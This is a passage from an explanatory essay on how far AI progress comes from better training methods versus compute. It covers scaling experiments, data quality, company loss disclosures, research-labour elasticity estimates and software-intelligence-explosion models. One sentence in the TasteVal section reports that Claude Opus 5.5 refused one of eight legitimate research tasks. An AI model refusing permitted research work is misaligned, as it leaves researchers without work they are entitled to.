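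The team couldn't test everything, so they drew on other people's work to allow a factor of 3 for better training text, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and about 2 for "mixture of experts" designs, which run only part of the network for each token. Even with these, the total is only about 76, and Ho and colleagues' figure is 290 times larger.

### Gains that grow with the computer

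That gap could close if some improvements are worth much more in large training runs than in small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes and compared them with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back directly at any earlier token.

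To reach a fairly poor loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. The lead grows because the two scaling laws have different exponents. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as *C*<sup>−0.07</sup> for the old method and as *C*<sup>−0.1</sup> for the new one. If the old method with compute *C* matches the new one with *C*/*f*, then

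(*C*/*f*)<sup>−0.1</sup> ∝ *C*<sup>−0.07</sup>, so *f* ∝ *C*<sup>0.3</sup>

If the compute-equivalent gain grows as compute to the power of 0.3, ten times as much compute about doubles it, because 10<sup>0.3</sup> is about 2. A gain of 8 at 10<sup>16</sup> operations becomes a gain of about 500 at 10<sup>22</sup>, even though the method hasn't improved.

Most improvements don't behave like this. The team also built a "Retro Transformer" by undoing four changes that researchers had made since 2017. Its loss fell at almost exactly the same rate as the modern version's, so those changes save about the same proportion of compute at every scale the team tried.

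The team found one other scale-dependent improvement, the Chinchilla correction. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that model and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it was based on small models and left out some of their parameters. The correction needed no new kind of network. It makes little difference for small models, so it gave almost no benefit to developers who couldn't afford a large run. The further a developer scales up, the more compute the old recipe wastes on a model that is too big for its training text.

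Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, and estimated how much each change would help at that scale.

| Change since 2012 | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
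| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total progress they could reconstruct. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times that total. Better data, many small, untested improvements, or an error in either estimate might explain the difference.

The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million, while GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. The LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the amount in the table. Over that distance, a small error in an exponent can change the result a lot. In the made-up example above, changing the old method's exponent from 0.07 to 0.08 reduces the gain at 10<sup>22</sup> operations from about 500 to about 130.

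The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. The team admits that better settings might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice and then switched, which isn't clear for many models.

Still, there is some independent support. The team's curves imply that the Transformer is 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, which require a much shorter extrapolation. Ho and colleagues had used a completely different method and estimated a 60-fold gain from the same change.

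Josephson gives another example of an idea whose value depends on scale. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs, appeared in 2019. Its inventors tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, so it didn't look very useful. It became important once models were large enough to run short of memory.

This gives considerable support to the view that hardware is the bottleneck. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain over the whole period. Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, brought a gain of about 32-fold over ten years. A laboratory that never scaled up would therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from better methods.

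But someone who thinks design is the bottleneck can point to the first row of the table. A single invention produced most of the gain, and the years of refinement before and after it produced much less. Without that invention, the same performance in 2023 would have taken hundreds of times as much computing power. Yudkowsky would expect roughly this pattern if progress depends on rare insights, even if he didn't expect this particular invention.

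### Cleaner text

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of training data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test themselves. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and an openly published recipe for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2's and ending with that of OLMo 2, an open research model. They trained models with combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

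The models couldn't be compared by their loss, because a model trained on one kind of text predicts that kind better. They were instead scored on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from 2019 to 2025 text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe reduced it only 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so better text helped old and new recipes about equally.

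Patel and Han report that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models, which is the ratio of a 12-fold efficiency gain from better data to a 3.7-fold gain from better models. This ratio exaggerates the difference because the gains multiply. Better data accounted for about 3.6 doublings of efficiency and better models for about 1.9, so data supplied roughly two-thirds of the progress they measured. That is still striking, given how much more attention new architectures get.

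Patel and Han's comparison doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues as much as it seems to. It starts in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the biggest change in the table. Its training runs use 10<sup>19</sup> operations, so it also captures little of the benefit of changes that help only in much larger runs.

The models probably gained much more from better selection of text than from having more of it. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 one drew on the whole internet, with a trained program picking out the useful pages. But by the usual Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10<sup>19</sup> operations needs only about 6 billion tokens, so the 2019 collection was already large enough. Because selection is a method, the result gives less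 support than it might seem to the view that knowledge and data are the bottleneck. AIs might be good at improving selection, because they can train a small model on each candidate set of text and see which does best.

Larger models may gain less from clean training text. A small model has limited capacity, so low-quality text takes up capacity that could have gone to something useful. A large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text. If a company filters too strictly, it has to train the model on the same pages many times, which works worse than using a larger supply of slightly worse pages.

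Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was making larger amounts of compute usable. As training runs grow, the numbers inside a network can explode or vanish, chips can run out of memory, and some steps can become impractically slow. Much research since 2019 has gone into solving these problems. Suppose a new method saves no compute at 10<sup>19</sup> operations but prevents a run of 10<sup>24</sup> from failing. In Patel and Han's experiment, this method would have a gain of 1, meaning no benefit, even though the larger model couldn't be trained without it.

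### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Academic researchers can't afford to repeat these experiments at the scale of a leading model, and until recently AI companies published very little that would help. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a record of the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for companies to agree on limits to how far they lower the loss until they can better understand and monitor their models.

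OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model always gave the right token a probability of a half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's models have since scored below 0.8, and the company says that one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

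METR noticed that most of the recent improvement came suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and about one year at the second.

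This doesn't show that methods suddenly began improving seven times as fast, because the chart plots loss against time rather than compute. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, then put two years of research into practice at once, and OpenAI followed it with larger runs on the compute it had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't insist that this is right, but thinks it is the explanation to beat. It fits the flat part of the chart well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was hardly better than GPT-4's almost three years earlier. If gw is right, the steep part of the chart combines two years of delayed ideas with a delayed increase in compute,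 and OpenAI's figures can't separate them. (They also can't show how much of the speedup came from AI doing some of the research.)

The measurements also have problems. OpenAI tested its models on a fairly small set of text from its own codebase. It also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that recent models might do better on this test simply because OpenAI trains them on more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports some evidence against this. Among 19 models that anyone can download, those that predicted code well also predicted ordinary web pages well, and his results hardly changed when he switched between the two.

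More fundamentally, loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference.

Ivanov tried to measure this more generally. He predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its pretraining loss and its release date. When two models had the same loss but were released a year apart, the newer one scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress (35% to 75%, given the uncertainty) seems to have come from something other than better prediction of text. Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for the leading companies' private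 models.

The two kinds of measure can also differ on when progress sped up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models broke from its earlier trend while two general capability indices didn't. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use a long answer. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it misses any gain from thinking for longer.

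Anthropic answered with its own figures in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) judges that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. This is the clearest judgment from anyone who has seen a leading company's full data. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was also first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, so one might have expected him to give more credit to computing power.

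The compute figures make his judgment believable. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, at most about five times what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, which was released three years earlier. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and at that rate the increase would have been around seventyfold. The comparison is between two companies and relies on an estimate for GPT-4, but it would have to be badly wrong for training compute to explain most of the improvement.

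Comparing Anthropic's loss curve directly with OpenAI's can't show which company has the better methods, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Kaplan says that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the latest, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Better prediction therefore still seems to go with greater ability, even if it isn't the only source of that ability.

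Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers also use it to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so some of what looks like algorithmic progress in the finished model depended on the company's spending on chips.

### Why there is no single share

Suppose a laboratory switches from an old method using 10<sup>18</sup> operations to a new method using 10<sup>22</sup>. The new method has no advantage in small runs, but at 10<sup>22</sup> operations it performs as well as the old one would with 10<sup>24</sup>. The table shows how much compute the old method would need to match each combination of method and run size.

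| | With 10<sup>18</sup> operations | With 10<sup>22</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| New method | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |

The laboratory has improved by six factors of ten in total. If it buys the hardware first, the hardware brings four of them and the new method then brings two, so the method's share is a third. If it adopts the method first, there is no improvement until the hardware arrives and brings all six, so the method's share is zero. The laboratory starts and finishes in the same place either way, and neither calculation is more correct than the other.

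Gundlach and colleagues' estimates have the same ambiguity. Between 10<sup>16</sup> and 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, compute grows by 6.1 factors of ten. Better methods are worth a factor of 20 at the bottom of that range and 3,360 at the top. Methods therefore get about 13% of the credit if they are counted before hardware, and about 37% if they are counted after it.

Dividing the factors of ten between compute and methods works only if a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Even then, the percentages don't measure how much progress would have been lost without one of the inputs. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a developer in 2023 would have been far behind with either 2012 methods or a 2012 hardware budget, with one 22,000th of the effective compute in the first case and one ten-millionth in the second.

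The speed of algorithmic progress also depends on which old method you compare with. If a company trained a bigger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without changing the method, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs get larger. The company could report that growth as rapid algorithmic progress, even though it had no new ideas. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at about twofold, so by that comparison the growth rate would be zero.

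This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that AI researchers could sustain a historical rate, such as threefold a year, on fixed hardware. Part of that rate may have come from larger training runs that made old ideas more valuable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for such an explosion but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare a new method with the one they were using a few months ago rather than with an LSTM. Training runs don't grow much over a few months, so growth in scale is less likely to be mistaken for better ideas.

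### The measurement that would help most

Raschka asked for a version of OpenAI's chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That would be a large improvement, because 2026 points on the same curve as GPT-4 would mean that OpenAI had only used more compute, while points well below it would mean that the company had found better methods or data.

It still wouldn't show how the new methods depend on scale, since OpenAI trained each model with one recipe at one size. To show that, a company would have to repeat Patel and Han's experiment with far larger models. It could train models using its 2023 and 2026 recipes with 10<sup>20</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations each. If the new recipe cut the computing power needed by a factor of 30 at every size, hardware and methods would have made separate contributions, and a researcher with a small computer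 could have found most of the improvements. If the factor grew from 3 to 30 to 300, most of the benefit would be available only to companies that had scaled up.

The company should also swap the two years' training text and compare the models' abilities after reinforcement learning as well as their loss. Otherwise it would miss the gains that Patel and Han found in data and the kind of gain that separates o3 from GPT-4o.

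This wouldn't be expensive by the industry's standards, since a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations costs about $1.4 million if chips rent for $2 an hour. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Pachocki writes that even publishing the loss took some consideration, because it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and they would learn much more from a full set of comparisons. But the companies probably have much of the information already. Davidson, who has asked them to publish it, guesses that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months.

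## Whether better thinking can replace experiments

An AI researcher usually has to think of a change to a training method and then train a model to test it. AI may soon make the thinking very cheap, but the training will still need chips. Suppose a company's AIs could do a thousand times as much research work as its staff do now, but the company bought no new hardware. Its methods might improve hundreds of times faster or no faster at all, depending on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

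### The effect of a thousand times more labour

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm with ten cars and ten drivers on each shift gains nothing from an eleventh driver, so its elasticity is close to zero. The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [*a* · *K*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*) · *L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

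Here *Y* is the speed of progress, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour, *a* is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarcer input dominates the average. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

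Give the two inputs equal weight and start both at 1, so that progress also starts at a speed of 1. Now multiply labour by 1,000 and leave compute alone. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and

*Y* = 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 2

Still more labour would shrink the second term towards nothing, but the first term would stay at 0.5, so progress could never more than double in speed. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and

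*Y* = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 31.6)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 266

| Elasticity | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, uses an elasticity of 1 with slightly unequal weights, so that the speed of progress equals labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. With the same compute, a thousand times the labour makes progress about 45 times faster. The exponents are largely guesswork. An exponent of 0.45 on compute means that the same researchers would work 2.8 times more slowly with a tenth of the chips, and Greenblatt based an earlier version on guesses and poll answers about how much such a cut would slow researchers down.

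*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that experiment compute alone drives better methods, partly to keep the model simple. On that assumption, a thousand times as much labour would not improve methods any faster.

### What AI companies chose to buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate the elasticity, σ, for AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 (27 company-years) and looked at how the companies responded to prices. If chips become half as expensive relative to researchers, a company that minimizes its costs will use 2<sup>σ</sup> times as much compute per researcher. This is 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5, and four times as much if σ is 2.

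The companies increased their compute so much as it got cheaper that the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58. If this estimate is right, the two are very good substitutes, and a thousand times the labour would speed up progress more than 300-fold.

But researchers may have to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run instead of its amount of compute. The elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is well within the margin of error of zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace these experiments at all.

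The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose, for example, that the price of compute falls tenfold relative to salaries, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much compute per researcher. That looks like an elasticity of 2, because 10<sup>2</sup> is 100. But suppose the company's largest training runs also grew a hundredfold. An experiment at, say, 1% of that size now needs a hundred times as much compute, so it costs ten times as much relative to a researcher's salary. The company runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before despite the higher price, which is an elasticity of zero.

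The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. The fraction is also doubtful, because research compute was nine times training compute if the estimate of 90% for experiments at OpenAI is right. An error in the fraction wouldn't change the elasticity if it were the same for every company and year, but it would if the true ratio shifted over the decade.

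The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the high estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below 1, which means that more labour eventually stops helping.

One reason to prefer the version with frontier experiments is that allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. Still, the sample is tiny and mostly shows a few companies scaling up everything at once. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive".

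### Davidson's replies to the bottleneck objection

Before these estimates existed, sceptics had to use a figure from outside AI. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, AI progress could never exceed five or six times its present speed, however many AI researchers a company had. Davidson responded in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025).

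Davidson argues that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Estimates of how easily labour can replace capital rely on data in which the ratio of the two often varies only about twofold, whereas AI could raise the ratio of research labour to compute by many factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that use whatever they have plenty of. He thinks fast AIs might reorganise AI research in this way within days or weeks.

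These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but the true figure could still be lower. Reorganising research might also require experiments, for instance to learn which small tests predict the results of large ones. As an extreme case, Davidson imagines unlimited AIs that do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so need no experiments. He doesn't think this is practical, and on fixed hardware it wouldn't work even in principle, because the AIs run on chips too and would use far more computation than the experiments they replaced.

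Davidson's reply about smaller experiments matters more. He says the relevant input is the number of experiments, not the amount of compute. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so a company can have more of both inputs without buying hardware. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and better methods don't increase their number. Davidson responds, as he did to Josephson, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow.

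Extrapolating from small models often works. Gundlach and colleagues saw the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grow even among very small models, so a team that tests a method at several small sizes can sometimes spot a scale-dependent algorithm without a large run. But Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken advice on model size also came from small models, and correcting it took about two years and some larger experiments. AIs might make fewer such mistakes, but they would still need an occasional large run to find the ones they did make.

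The record of the past decade is weaker evidence than Davidson suggests. Each new flagship model was also an experiment at the largest scale yet, and on fixed hardware these ever-larger experiments would stop. The record may also partly reflect the effect of growing hardware on a few scale-dependent algorithms, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a copy of Davidson's essay, doubts that companies ran fewer near-frontier experiments, since a company that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million could still put half its budget into 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the total. Davidson admits he isn't confident about this.

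He also expects AIs to get more out of each experiment by choosing carefully, stopping failures early and making every piece of code faster. Some of these savings have clear limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if code uses a chip at 50% efficiency, that efficiency can at most double. The savings from better choices are limited too. If one in five of a researcher's ideas works, perfect foresight would cut the experiments needed for each success from five to one. To go further, the researcher would need ideas that are worth more when they succeed.

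Davidson's remaining argument is that the ceilings in the table are too low, because he finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, support this intuition by imagining a company with the same compute as today's companies but fewer researchers and less time. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, Greenblatt describes a company whose staff think ten times more slowly than people, and whose best researcher is as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If that company would make progress ten times more slowly, then a company whose staff think ten times faster than people, and are all as good as the best, should make progress perhaps ten times faster. He says it would be odd if the benefits of better staff stopped exactly at the level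 of OpenAI's researchers.

The benefits of more labour could well start to fall off near the present level, because companies choose how many chips to buy based on what their staff can use. A company whose staff can design ten experiments a week will buy enough chips to run about ten. More labour helps until those chips are all busy, and after that any extra experiments have to wait.

Greenblatt has a better argument from history. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in thirteen years, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should now be so scarce relative to compute that more chips would be useless, but companies keep buying them. Davidson accepts this as an objection to the simple formula, but thinks it is weaker if the formula counts near-frontier experiments instead of total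 compute, because their number has changed much less. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often researchers need big experiments.

Davidson estimates an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, and says that compute probably wouldn't hold back the early stages of a software intelligence explosion. But his formula gives quite different speedups across that range. A thousand times the labour gives a tenfold speedup at the low end and a 32-fold speedup at the high end, and 100,000 times the labour gives 20-fold and 316-fold. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speedup when AI takes over the research.

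### Better judgment as a substitute for chips

The elasticity mostly measures what happens when a company adds researchers of the same quality. Better judgment can help even if the elasticity is zero. If a company is short of chips, researchers who learned as much from half as many experiments would double its progress, just as buying twice as many chips would.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this kind of judgment in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight research tasks on subjects such as selecting training text and making models resist malicious prompts. The model under test only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran it on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and models were compared with the best human attempt at each task. A model was twice as efficient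 as the expert if it took 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, which made little difference to the result. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. Their final scores doubled about every 15 months throughout, so models have mainly been reaching good results sooner.

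Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. The models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that nothing would change and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030.

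The benefit of extra thinking by the same model was less clear. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it cost 53% more and became 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval for that efficiency ratio ran from 0.86 to 2.18.

So better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, at least on small problems with a clear score. It is much less certain that it can save as many at the frontier. Forty hours on one chip is roughly 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, less than a millionth of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run. The tasks also gave quick and reliable feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts had not had the scoring method withheld, but real research usually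 looks more like the version without it.

TasteVal also gave every researcher the problem to solve. Choosing problems may be harder for AI. Anthropic's separate test, TASTE, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with its preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model agreed 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. *rTaste* (2026) found that AI agents were better at taking a paper's obvious next steps than at moving beyond it, though it had no human results for comparison.

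Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' final submissions, and about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, for any component that didn't already exist in the literature, and found none. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have required an invention.

The projections built on TasteVal depend on ignoring these differences. If TasteVal's recent trend continued and applied equally to frontier research, including the choice of problems, one forecasting model's median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

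### How to measure the elasticity

A company could find out much more by giving comparable research teams different compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials for this purpose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary both labour and compute, using AI labour instead of people to save money. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

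The survey would be easy to run but hard to learn from, because no manager can guess precisely enough to tell one elasticity from another. With equal weights, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1, and by 46% if it is 2.

Much larger differences in compute budget would distinguish between the possible elasticities. A team with a hundredth of the usual compute would work at 2% of its normal speed if the elasticity is 0.5, at 10% if it is 1, and at 30% if it is 2. Cutting a few teams' compute would also cost far less than giving them a hundred times as many researchers.

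The company would then have to test every team's best method in the same large training run. Otherwise a team with few chips might appear to do well with a method that only helps small models. Teams that had lost most of their chips would also need several months to learn to work without them.

Using AI teams would make the comparison cheaper and also fairer, because a company could give identical copies of one AI different compute budgets. It could also vary the number of copies and how long they think, to measure how much thinking replaces a given amount of compute. The result would apply only to AIs of that ability, so the company would have to repeat the experiment with each new model.

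## When self-improvement sustains itself on fixed hardware

Suppose AIs have taken over all the research at an AI company, and the company buys no more chips. Each software improvement lets the same chips do more research, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up if research capacity grows faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and slows down if it doesn't.

### Returns to software research

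Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express this as a single number, *r*, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done on the software so far) doubles once. If *r* is 2, doubling that input makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, the input has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

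To double efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before. But if AI labour is proportional to software efficiency, the company also has twice as much labour after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the last. With an *r* of 1.2, a doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before, and twice the labour finishes it in 0.89 of the time. With an *r* of 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. At exactly 1, the extra labour and the extra difficulty cancel out, and every doubling takes the same time. That makes 1 the threshold for a software intelligence explosion.

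The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 100 days.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 days | 1,600 days | 51,200 days | 280 years |
| 0.8 | 119 days | 200 days | 476 days | 6.7 years |
| 1 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 1.2 | 89 days | 63 days | 35 days | 1.7 years |
| 2 | 71 days | 25 days | 4 days | 11 months |

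If *r* stayed at 1.2 forever, efficiency would become infinite after about two and a half years. Nobody expects that, because *r* has to fall as software approaches its physical limit, where it reaches zero. Eth and Davidson see no particular reason to think this limit is just above the efficiency of the first AIs that can do all of the research.

An *r* below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. In one of their examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but the company still completes five doublings in 300 days, a 32-fold gain. They guess that this is roughly as fast as the best AI improves today with new chips.

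### How high *r* might be

Researchers can estimate *r* while people still do most of the work, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Eth and Davidson collect several estimates from Epoch AI. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve one kind of logic puzzle.

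They then adjust these figures upwards to about 1 to 4, mainly because measuring efficiency on old tasks misses new abilities. They next cut the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had growing computing power for their experiments and a company with fixed hardware would not. Both adjustments are guesses. In the table above, the final range corresponds to anywhere from 11 months to 280 years for the same thousandfold gain.

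Ho and Whitfill's later estimate for language models, in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, is 1.89, with a range entirely above 1. But they also think the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

The calculation behind the table also treats labour as the only input to research, so it leaves out the chips that experiments need. It leaves out the months it can take to train a new model. It assumes that twice as many AIs do twice as much useful work, though many of them would probably have the same ideas. It starts from AIs that can already do every part of the research, which no AI in 2026 can do.

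### Tadepalli's two conditions

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI considers what happens while AI can do only part of the research. Tadepalli objects to measuring research labour as a single quantity, because this implies that enough weak researchers add up to a strong one. By that measure, some number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

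He instead divides AI research into many tasks and tracks capability, the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. He holds the hardware and the number of human researchers fixed.

Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and the company has an unlimited supply of AI labour. The human researchers can now spend all their time on the other 10%, but research can't go faster than they do. In Tadepalli's model, the most research the company can do is

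*L* · (1 − *α*)<sup>−1/(1 − σ)</sup>

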